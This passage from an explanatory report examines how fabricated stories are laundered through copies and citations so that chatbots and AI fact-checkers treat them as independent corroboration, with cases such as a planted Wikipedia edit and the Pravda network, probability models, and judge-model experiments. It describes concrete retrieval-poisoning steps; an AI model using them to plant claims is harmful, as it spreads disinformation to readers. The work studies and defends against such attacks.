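The measurement doesn't cover motives or whether the stories were true, but the reasons in the table are mostly contracts and common ownership, which suggests that most copying is innocent. Copying is therefore a poor sign of deception, and a fact-checker that discarded every copied story would lose a lot of accurate reporting. It should instead count a wire story in fifty newspapers as one report, whether the story is true or false. Attackers can exploit this copying, because once one newsroom accepts a false story, its partners may spread it in good faith.

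### An invented champion

Showing that laundering changed an answer requires a single origin, several documents that look separate, and evidence that the system relied on their agreement. Documented cases usually have only the first two.

Ron Stoner came close to providing all three in an experiment he described in 2026. He chose *6 Nimmt!*, a real card game that, as far as he knew, has no world championship. He registered a website for about 12 dollars and posted a press release there saying he had won the title in Munich. He then added a paragraph about his invented victory to the game's Wikipedia article, citing only the press release. The work took about twenty minutes. Several leading chatbots later named him as the champion.

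Stoner calls this circular citation, although the links ran only one way, from Wikipedia to his website. The reader's reasoning could still be circular. A reader who doubted the Wikipedia paragraph could follow its footnote to a press release that agreed with it and be reassured, even though Stoner had written both. The paragraph's only source was a website registered at about the time of the edit, a pattern that software could look for. The edit had lasted since early 2025 and disappeared within minutes after his account of it was published.

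This is the clearest case of laundering, since one author produced two documents that appeared to confirm each other, one of them on a trusted site. It is weaker evidence that laundering affected the chatbots' answers, because Stoner asked them his question with both documents in place and did not report a test with the website alone.

A similar stunt suggests that the website alone might have been enough. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a journalist who published an article on his personal website ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, chatbots including Google's Gemini were repeating the claim. No second document supported it, so this was retrieval poisoning without laundering. In both experiments, the subject was so obscure that the search could find almost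 nothing else about it.

### The Pravda network

The largest documented operation is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spreads pro-Kremlin material and is unrelated to the newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts about 150 sites and, citing NewsGuard, reports that they produce no original content. They gather material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hovhannisyan and colleagues cite an estimate that the network publishes more than 3 million articles a year.

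According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR, analysed the sources of several hundred thousand articles from the German edition, which has published more than 800,000 since June 2023. Telegram channels made up 80% of the sources. Some belonged to state media such as Russia Today, while others had names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". A state broadcaster's message can therefore reach a reader as a Telegram post and again as a news article, with a different apparent publisher each time. The 80% is a count of sources by type and doesn't show how many of the channels were repeating one another.

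The network also uses Wikipedia. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, reports that the French agency Viginum documented systematic insertion of links to Pravda sites into Wikipedia articles. According to these findings, the network reposts and translates material and seeks citations from a trusted site, which has the structure of laundering whatever its operators intend.

Their intentions are less certain. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this kind of mass publishing wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) reports more direct evidence of such an aim in a different project, from the leaked documents of an organisation that works for the Kremlin.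 The documents describe a fake German-language Wikipedia, with more than 200,000 pages so far, which the organisation hopes AI systems will draw on. They do not show that the plan has worked.

There is little evidence that the Pravda network changes chatbots' answers. In NDR's own test, chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries. NewsGuard has published more alarming results, and TV3.lt's *Tyrimas verčia griebtis už galvos* recounts one from 2025. Six chatbots repeated as fact a quotation from a forged television report in which the speaker of Moldova's parliament appeared to insult Moldovans. Some cited Pravda pages that derived from the forgery, but the account doesn't show that any chatbot repeated the quotation because several Pravda pages agreed, and a single page might have had the same effect.

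### Demos's test of five models

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a test that used material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU and US sanctions. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group, founded the operation in 2021. Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu* explains that Demos wrote questions in English, French and German about 50 of the foundation's narratives. Demos put the questions to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

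Lead researcher Carl Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that the model served the operation's purpose in 16.6% of the 3,000 responses, for instance by repeating a claim uncritically. In another 30.9%, it discussed the claim without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. According to Lasi.lv, 52% of the responses rejected or rebutted the claims. The responses cited the operation's content through 437 links across a group of sites that reinforce one another. Miller calls this way of making one source look like many "synthetic laundering".

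The 437 links are a total over all 3,000 responses and 50 narratives. They show that one organisation's material was available at many addresses, but not how many of those addresses supplied the same story to a single answer. The summaries Demos published also don't compare answers based on one link with answers based on several. The test therefore documents a laundering operation and shows models citing a bad source, but it doesn't measure how spreading the material across many addresses affects their answers.

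*Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, objects that the test could not separate what the models retrieved from what they remembered from training. The distinction matters because DFRLab has found Pravda content in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as training data. Citations show that a model found the operation's pages, but without a comparison run with search switched off, it is hard to tell how much those pages contributed to its answer.

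The other objection is to Demos's evidence that the operation designed its sites for AI systems. Miller reports that 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. According to the blog, this comes from a setting that a common WordPress plugin switches on by default. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), an article about the Demos report, has the same setting. Because the setting is so widespread, it is weak evidence that the sites were designed for AI systems.

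The choice of models also limits the result. One was GPT-4.1 Mini. OpenAI replied that it no longer uses this model and had offered it only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

### Chatbots that rejected the false story

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, reports a more favourable result. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Popular chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They also left a false narrative unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. NPR counted a search as a failure if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information.

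AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the difference lay partly in how the chatbots used the pages. In one answer, ChatGPT was asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, and it wrote that the reported numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". It had traced several reports to a common origin, or at least to sources on the same side, as a fact-checker in Tarnbeck would need to do. NPR gives this as an example, not as a measured rate.

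AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. They debunked most of the narratives, but they left false ones unchallenged more often than search engines did. Google's summaries usually succeeded and Microsoft Bing's usually failed. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. All the questions were in English and about stories that NewsGuard had already investigated, so a search could often find a correction. The gap between Demos's 52% and NPR's three quarters is not good evidence of progress, because the models and the stories were different.

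Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argued that chatbots repeat Pravda claims less because of deliberate seeding than because of gaps in coverage. They were responding to a March 2025 NewsGuard report in which chatbots repeated Pravda claims in 33% of answers. The report didn't include its full list of questions, and they objected that it had counted some answers that warned about the claim as failures. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

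All 34 citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's highly specific questions produced 14, and the other 20 came from questions that the researchers had based on details found only in Pravda stories. Three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite the network when a question falls in a data void, meaning a subject on which a search finds little reliable material. They would have expected citations across all kinds of question if the seeding had worked more generally.

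Four of the 34 answers used a Pravda page to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". This framing helps a launderer slightly, because it treats a network that repeats other people's claims as a separate party to the dispute.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* used only 13 questions, all asked on a single day, and acknowledges that the chatbots may have made up some of the false claims themselves. Its main conclusion also conflicts less with deliberate seeding than it first appears to, because a gap in coverage explains why a search returns a bad page but not why someone published it. Stoner picked his card game because so little had been written about it. Lawfare likewise describes false narratives that spread through fringe outlets until they fill a data void and reach AI summaries. The study is evidence against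 the idea that mass publishing has changed what chatbots repeat on every subject, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that mass publishing works where nothing else has been published.

A claim can contain such a gap even when its subject is well documented. The regulator's record covers the lead level in Tarnbeck, but there is probably no official page about whether the authority hid a failed result, because there was no failed result. A search on that sub-claim might find only the fabricated page and pages derived from it.

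## How much repeated evidence is worth

Suppose a search on the cover-up returns three pages that all say the authority hid a failed result. How much this should raise a fact-checker's confidence depends on how often such pages are right and whether their authors worked separately. A fact-checker who knows both can use probability theory to calculate the increase exactly.

### The likelihood ratio

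The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A report that is right 65% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, will support a true claim with probability 0.65 and a false one with probability 0.35. Its support therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86.

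To update a belief, the fact-checker multiplies the odds by this ratio and converts the result back to a probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Starting from even odds, one supporting report raises the odds that a claim is true to 1.86 to 1, a probability of 0.65. Each further independent report multiplies the odds by 1.86, so three reports give about 6.4 to 1, or 0.865. Reports are independent if, given whether the claim is true, one being right does not make another more likely to be right. A copy is not independent at all, because it is right exactly when its original is right.

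Ten independent reports would give odds of 488 to 1, or a probability of 99.8%, whereas ten copies of one report justify only 65%. If a fact-checker counts the copies as independent, its probability implies an error in about one such claim in 490, but it will be wrong about one in three. With a lower initial probability, it takes more copies to produce the same error. From 10%, one report raises the probability to 17%, but ten copies counted separately still raise it to 98%.

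Counting a planted page and its copies as one piece of evidence limits the damage but still treats the page as an honest report, which can give it too much weight. An attacker publishes a story whether or not it is true, so the likelihood ratio of a planted page is close to 1, and the page should hardly change the fact-checker's belief.

### Reports that share a source but not every error

Many reports are only partly independent, more so than copies but less so than separate witnesses. If three reporters listen to the same official, the official may be mistaken, and each reporter may mishear. A second report helps establish what the official said, but not whether it was true.

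*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) models this situation for claims that are either true or false. The source is right with probability a, and each report reverses what the source said with probability e. The chance that a single report is right is therefore a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, which the paper holds at 0.65. Dependence is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At dependence 0, the source is always right and each report independently reverses it 35% of the time. At dependence 1, the source is right 65% of the time and every report repeats it exactly.

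The probability that all three reports support the claim is:

- a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ if the claim is true
- (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ if it is false

At dependence 0.3, a is 0.749 and e is 0.199. The two probabilities are then 0.387 and 0.135, a ratio of 2.87. One report has a ratio of 1.86, so the three together are worth 1.702 independent reports.

| Dependence | Second report adds | Third report adds | Three reports are worth | Probability from even odds | Limit for any number of agreeing reports |
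|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 0.865 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 0.741 | 0.749 |
| 0.6 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.650 |

The limit in the last column is the accuracy of the source. Many reports can remove all doubt about what the source said, but they cannot make the source more accurate. At dependence 0.3, three reports come within one percentage point of the limit.

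The model does not cover a rewrite that adds new reporting. If the Tarnbeck journalist had reworded the fabricated page and also phoned the laboratory, the call would be a second source, and the fact-checker would have to count it separately from the reworded material in the same article.

### The effective number of reports

Reports can also give estimates of a quantity, such as the lead level in the water. Suppose k reports have normally distributed errors (the familiar bell curve) of equal size, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. Together they are worth

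effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent reports. The formula comes from the variance of their average. If each error has variance v, the average of k independent reports has variance v/k. Correlation raises this to v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, because the shared part of the errors does not cancel out. The effective number is the count of independent reports that would have the same variance.

At ρ = 0.5, three reports are worth 1.5, ten are worth 1.82 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of reports is worth more than two. In general the limit is 1/ρ, because the formula can be rewritten as 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] and the term (1 − ρ)/k approaches zero as k grows. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". Even weak correlation has a large effect. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) gives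 the example of ρ = 0.1, where a hundred trials and a thousand trials are both worth about ten.

The formula is exact only for this kind of error. For three true-or-false reports, it gives 1.875 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, slightly more than the 1.702 and 1.274 in the table. The gap widens with more reports. At a correlation of 0.3, the formula approaches 3.33, but agreeing reports in the binary model are never worth more than about 1.77. A fact-checker that applied the formula to true-or-false reports would still overcount them.

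Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors correlate among language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.18 independent ones, and adding similar models could not raise this above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A pipeline that asks several models for a verdict on the same evidence can therefore overcount votes as well as documents.

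### Why more agents do not bring more evidence

Some pipelines give the same page to several agents, each a language model working on part of the task, and then combine their reports. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* explains why combining these reports does not add evidence. In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. The paper calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond what the reports already collected provide, regardless of who wrote it or how different it looks.

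Under its "no-minting" principle, reports derived only from one body of evidence cannot, even together, contain more information about the truth than that evidence does. This follows from a standard theorem that processing data can lose information but cannot create it. Later reports can still be useful, because a second agent may notice a table that the first one missed, but no agent can recover a measurement that was never in the document. An agent may also add something it learned in training, which then has to count as another source.

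The paper tested repeated reading with a small language model and memos about 300 invented companies. The model estimated each company's revenue from figures in a memo, which could differ from the true revenue. A program then combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. When the program treated all readings as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one reading, but only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo. With 16 readings of 16 separate memos, it did so 92.7% of the time, so the failure came from the readings sharing a memo, not from the number of readings.

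The readings agreed in their errors for two reasons. The first was the memo's own error, which accounted for about a third of the variance. If the model's misreadings had been independent, 32 readings would have been worth about 2.8. The second was that the model tended to misread a given memo the same way each time, with a correlation of about 0.72 between its misreadings. Together, the two causes produced a correlation of about 0.81, which made 32 readings worth only about 1.2.

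When the program allowed for both causes, its range contained the true revenue between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. This correction was tried only after a simpler one had failed, but its settings were estimated from separate memos. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, since the experiment used one small model and one artificial task. Using several different models might help, but Kohli found that models from different companies can still share many errors.

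### Three ways to count

A fact-checker that does not know exactly how the reports depend on each other might use a fixed rule. Shao and colleagues compared several in their binary model, with two independent sources and three reports from each. One rule counts all six reports as independent. Another counts each source once, using its earliest report. A third also counts each source once, but uses the majority of its three reports.

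The table shows each rule's typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of its mean squared distance from the correct probability.

| Rule | Dependence 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Each source's earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Each source's majority | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Counting every report is right only when the reports err independently, and the earliest-report rule is right only when they are exact copies. At dependence 0.3, the earliest-report rule is still worse than counting every report. The majority rule is better than the earliest-report rule at every dependence level below 1, and better than counting every report at 0.3 and above.

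The majority rule and the earliest-report rule both give each source one vote, but they differ when a source's reports disagree. If two reports support the claim and one opposes it, one supporting report cancels the opposing one and the other counts in full, at any dependence below 1. The majority rule therefore gives a split source the right weight and errs only by giving too little weight to a source whose reports all agree. The earliest-report rule picks the opposing report a third of the time.

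An attacker could exploit either rule. Shao and colleagues point out that keeping the earliest report gives a source's vote to whoever controls the order of arrival. Under the majority rule, an attacker could publish several distorted summaries of the regulator's record. If the fact-checker grouped them with the record as one source, the summaries would outvote the record, whereas the earliest-report rule would keep the record if it came first.

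Removing reports with identical wording does not replace knowing their sources. Shao and colleagues also tested a rule that removes such duplicates. When every report used the same sentence, the rule kept at most one report for each answer, even if all six had erred independently. It removed nothing when every report was worded differently, even if the reports were fully dependent.

These error figures are averages over randomly generated claims, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Counting every report is least accurate when the reports all agree and are fully dependent, as planted copies are, and the error grows with the number of copies. Counting copies only once prevents this, but a fact-checker that mistook ten independent reports for copies would lower a justified probability of 0.998 to 0.65.

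### What the Tarnbeck documents are worth

The fabricated page and its five descendants support the sub-claim that the lead test failed, and the regulator's record contradicts it. Suppose the fact-checker starts from even odds and assumes that each web document is right 65% of the time and the regulator 95%. These reliabilities are invented for the example. The regulator's record divides the odds that the test failed by 0.95/0.05, or 19.

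| How the fact-checker treats the six documents | Their combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the test failed, given the record |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent reports | 41 | 68% |
| One source retold six times, with dependence 0.3 | 2.98 | 14% |
| One report | 1.86 | 9% |
| A fabrication that would have appeared either way | 1 | 5% |

If the fact-checker counted all six documents separately, it would accept the false story despite a much more reliable record. Four documents would leave the story's probability at 38%, and the fifth would raise it to 54%. Recognising that the six share an origin is enough to reverse the verdict, and how closely they follow that origin matters much less. Roughly tracing where the documents came from would therefore be more useful here than precisely estimating how dependent they are.

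The claim that the authority hid a failed result is more vulnerable because no official record contradicts it. Counting the six documents separately would raise its probability from 50% to 98%, while counting them as one report would raise it to 65%. A fact-checker that knew about the fabrication would leave it at 50%.

### What the fact-checker would need to know

To do these calculations, a fact-checker needs to know how reliable each report is, how dependent the reports are on one another, and which reports share a source. Shao and colleagues supplied all of this in the prompts for their experiments. They leave for future work the case where the dependence is unknown and the record of shared sources is imperfect.

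Reliability is hard to estimate because it varies with the subject. A local paper may be accurate about football but careless about water chemistry. An error in the estimate also compounds with each additional report. Three independent, agreeing reports justify a confidence of 0.865 if each is right 65% of the time, and 0.964 if each is right 75% of the time.

Measuring dependence requires many earlier cases in which the same sources reported on claims whose truth is now known. Kohli had 1,000 test items, each labelled by 100 people. No comparable record exists for a new campaign page and a local forum. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, warn that the formula for the effective number does not directly apply when the correlation is unknown.

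The source map is usually incomplete, partly because software that matches wording misses paraphrases. When the software does link a group of articles, the links don't show which article came from which. Metales and colleagues note that two articles that each summarise a press release and a third that copies one of them would appear as a single copy chain.

The content of the reports also cannot always show which are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* proves this with two reports that agree. If each is right 65% of the time, the correct probability that their shared claim is true is 0.65 if one copied the other and 0.775 if they are independent. The reports look the same in both cases, so any single estimate must be off by at least 0.063 in one of them.

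A fact-checker can still allow for uncertainty about whether reports are copies. Suppose that, before seeing whether three reports agree, it thinks they are equally likely to be copies or independent. Copies always agree, while three independent reports of this reliability all agree only 32% of the time, so seeing all three agree raises the chance of copying from 50% to 76%. The probability of the claim is then 0.70, which is below the midpoint between 0.65 (if the reports are copies) and 0.865 (if they are independent). With ten agreeing reports, copying becomes almost certain and the probability falls back to about 0.65.

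## Whether language models count copies as independent witnesses

Ten reports that are probably copies should leave a fact-checker about as confident as one report would. But most pipelines have no program that adjusts for copies. The judge model reads the passages and gives a verdict, so how much repetition counts depends on the model. Researchers have tested this by adding copies without explaining where they came from, and by stating which reports share a source to see whether the model takes that into account.

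### Three reports instead of one

Metales and colleagues ran the most direct test, using 80 false claims about invented people, whom no model could have learned about in training. Each claim came with up to ten reports from invented news outlets, and a judge model answered "true" or "false". The table shows the share of false claims that each of the four judge models accepted.

| What the judge read | Llama 3.2 (3B) | phi4 (14B) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
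|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Without a report, no judge accepted more than 1% of the claims. Two extra copies changed Llama 3.2's answer from false to true on 52 of the 80 claims and phi4's on 55. Neither model changed an answer in the other direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so its acceptance rate had almost no room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's increase could be due to chance, since it switched to "true" on 22 claims and to "false" on 12.

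These shares don't show how much the judges' confidence rose, because a judge already close to answering "true" needs only a small increase to do so. The effect persisted when phi4 could also answer "unsure". It then accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three copies. The judges also accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so repetition made them more likely to accept a claim whether or not it was true.

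Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer input may explain the drop for Llama 3.2, whose acceptance also fell when the three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. It doesn't explain phi4's drop, since phi4 still accepted 93% of claims in that test. Some of phi4's answers with ten copies ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance only from 50% to 61%.

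All four judges are older than the models that companies now deploy, and Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small enough to run on a personal computer. The experiment shows that the effect can be very large, but not that it is equally large in current systems.

### Outlets and wording

The judges responded to different signs of agreement. Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so its verdicts depended on the number of outlets. Phi4 accepted more claims when one outlet repeated them, and more still when the copies came from different outlets. The number of outlets made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts, but the wording did, and the model accepted every claim that three outlets reported in different words.

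Metales and colleagues replaced the invented outlets with Reuters, AP and BBC News, and no judge accepted more claims as a result. When the three texts were identical, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to 50%. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rival agencies may look suspicious.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for varied wording is partly reasonable, because reporters who work separately use different words and nothing in the prompt showed that the reports had a common author. But a language model can produce the same variety in seconds. Rewording a planted story therefore makes it more persuasive to Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as harder to trace.

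*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026), a study using 1,635 controversial questions and 15,058 documents, found that several rewordings of one argument could sway a model more than distinct documents that independently supported the same answer. If that held for fact-checking, a launderer who reworded one source could be more persuasive than an honest side with several real sources. Because controversial questions have no agreed answer, the study shows that models changed their answers but not that they became less accurate. Larger models were more resistant to changing their answers.

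Naphade also found that the models did not faithfully explain how they had reached their answers. A model may therefore cite one strong document when three weak ones influenced its answer.

### Repetition against a rival source

A fact-checker often finds evidence both for and against a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models conflicting information from different types of sources, all invented so that what the models had learned about real newspapers or agencies would not affect the result. The models consistently preferred institutional sources, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

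This experiment most closely resembles the conflict in Tarnbeck, where the regulator's record contradicts a story on a campaign page. The repeated texts were exact copies, which a pipeline can remove fairly easily before the model reads them. Schuster and colleagues changed the model instead. Their method reduced the bias towards repeated information by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Any loss of those preferences matters, because a fact-checker should usually keep preferring an official measurement to a forum post.

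A model's prior knowledge can also make it less likely to believe reports. Metales and colleagues included false versions of well-known facts in their experiment. With no report, phi4 accepted 7% of these, and with three copies it accepted 24%, far below its 90% for invented people. However, it also accepted only 20% of legitimate updates to known facts when it read three copies. A judge that relies on its memory can therefore reject recent news along with false reports.

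*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes this contest between memory and evidence mathematically. Before a model sees any evidence, it gives some probability to each possible answer. Evidence for a particular answer then changes the odds between that answer and another roughly as follows:

new odds = (old odds)ʷ × effect of the evidence

Here w is the weight of the model's initial opinion. It is 1 for a model that updates by the rules of probability, but it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in arithmetic tests of nine models. Suppose a model initially considers the true answer nine times as likely as a false one, and a report favours the false one by three to one. The correct new odds are three to one for the true answer. If w is 0.4, the initial odds shrink to about 2.4 to one, and the report then makes the false answer slightly more likely than the true one.

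The study, which covered twelve models and more than ten million trials, also found that the same evidence can improve a weaker model and harm a stronger one. Outside answers help a model that is usually wrong, but they put more correct answers at risk in a model that is usually right. The combined effect of successive pieces of evidence was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Some reduction is appropriate when reports share a source, but applying it to independent reports gives them too little weight.

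### When copies change nothing

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*. They asked four models 1,900 questions about fictional events and supplied up to five documents with enough information to answer each question. The extra documents were exact copies of the first, paraphrases, or different documents about the same event, such as a news story, a blog post and an encyclopaedia entry. The table shows how often the models answered correctly.

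| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five different documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference, while different documents helped every model. The judge experiment also tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, in a compressed form. Two extra copies raised its acceptance of false claims from 6% to 71% in that experiment, but here they lowered its accuracy only from 69.6% to 68.5%. Much of the difference between the two findings must therefore come from the tasks.

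In the test by Ross and colleagues, the prompt instructed the models to answer from the documents, and no document contradicted another. A wrong answer usually meant that the model had failed to extract the fact, not that it had treated it as doubtful, and repeating a paragraph doesn't make a missed fact easier to find. In the judge experiment, the model could find the claim easily but had to decide whether to accept it, so copies could reduce its uncertainty. Schuster and colleagues tested conflicting sources, where repetition could change which one the model favored.

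A question-answering system can still be vulnerable to a single false page. Ross and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the fictional documents, so a similar score on planted documents would mean that the model had repeated the attacker's claim. Extra copies of a page add little when one copy can already be enough to determine the answer, as it nearly was for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

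The benefit of different documents does not show that models recognise independent sources either, because all the events were fictional and none of the documents came from separate investigation. Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to variety of genre. When they removed documents that contained the answer's wording, Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five. But models found the answer much more often in a single encyclopaedia entry than in a single social media post (80% against 53%), so a set of five genres probably helped partly because it included a document that was easier to understand.

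The Tarnbeck story also reaches the fact-checker as a news item, a wiki paragraph and a forum summary. This variety of genres could make the claim easier for a model to extract without making the story better supported.

### Recognising a shared source without using it

A model might count copies as separate evidence because it can't recognise their shared source. It can also miscount them despite recognising a shared source in another task, as Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) found in medicine in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report and later analyses of the same patients. Medical reviewers link these papers and count the trial once, because a second paper does not add a second group of patients.

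One of their cases concerns the migraine drug erenumab. The initial evidence comes from a trial called STRIVE, and the two possible additions are a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a separate trial called ARISE. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to choose which addition was independent. In another, it received the initial evidence with only one addition, judged the claim, and marked whether the new report was independent corroboration.

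GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts in each of three such cases. But in the separate judging task, it marked the later paper from the original trial as independent in all five attempts per case. However, it correctly handled exact repeats and inputs with nothing added in all 45 attempts across nine cases.

The two tasks differ in difficulty. When choosing the more independent of two papers, the model can compare them, whereas in the judging task it sees one added paper and has to do much else as well. The researchers measured how the model labelled the paper, not whether it reached a wrong medical verdict. A later analysis can also add useful information without adding another trial. Even so, a fact-checker that mislabels the paper would report two independent confirmations when it has only one.

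The study is also small. The full comparison covered 14 cases, and most of them tested other skills, such as recognising evidence about the wrong patients. Repeating a question five times shows that an answer is stable but doesn't add cases. Two later cases about shared trials each produced the same error in four of five attempts. Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B showed the gap in some cases, but invalid responses prevented several comparisons.

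In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) ran a larger test of the difference between recognising and using information, with 13 models and 500 scenarios. In these scenarios, observers' records, such as photographs or logs, support conflicting answers, and messengers pass the records on without adding anything. Because there is no correct answer until a trusted record settles the dispute, the researchers changed one feature at a time and measured how often the model's choice changed.

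The clearest gap concerned the observers' track records. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, identified the more reliable observer 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two track records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the more reliable observer every time and always reversed its choice when the records were swapped.

Models could respond strongly to the independence of sources when the scenario described it. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 percentage points, and adding a second speaker who relied on the same record changed them by 5.7 points. When the second speaker relied on a separate record, the change was 58.7 points. The corresponding change from a shared to a separate record was 75.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 for GPT-6 Sol. A fact-checker needs roughly this pattern, though a large response may still be too large or too small.

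The pattern also depended on the other evidence. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues varied whether observers shared records, along with the observers' track records and the quality of the evidence. Independence still changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55.0, but GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol may have followed the track records so closely that independence could have little effect, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

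Models can also fail to use their own correct judgments in tasks that don't involve shared sources. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* describes logic problems in which models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when solving the problem. Pipeline designers therefore can't assume that a model will use a fact just because it answers a direct question about that fact correctly. Krishna and colleagues suggest, but did not run, a test of a two-stage design in which the model first identifies the shared trial and then receives its own answer when judging the claim.

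### Stating where the reports came from

If a model doesn't take shared origins into account unprompted, the pipeline could state them. Metales and colleagues tested this with three reports from different outlets. In one version, a note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. In another, a table listed the same original story beside each outlet. They also tried a false note that called the copies independent. The table below gives the share of false claims accepted.

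| What the prompt added | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reports, nothing added | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Identical reports, one-source note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Identical reports, provenance table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
| Identical reports, false note of independence | 75% | 84% | 95% | 69% |
| Different wordings, note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

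The one-source note made no significant difference to Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.2 responded more to the table than to the note, while phi4 responded to neither. When the reports were worded differently, even Gemini 2.5 Flash did not respond to the note, which is a serious weakness because laundered stories are often reworded. The false note did not significantly raise any judge's acceptance, so an attacker would have gained little by labelling copies as independent.

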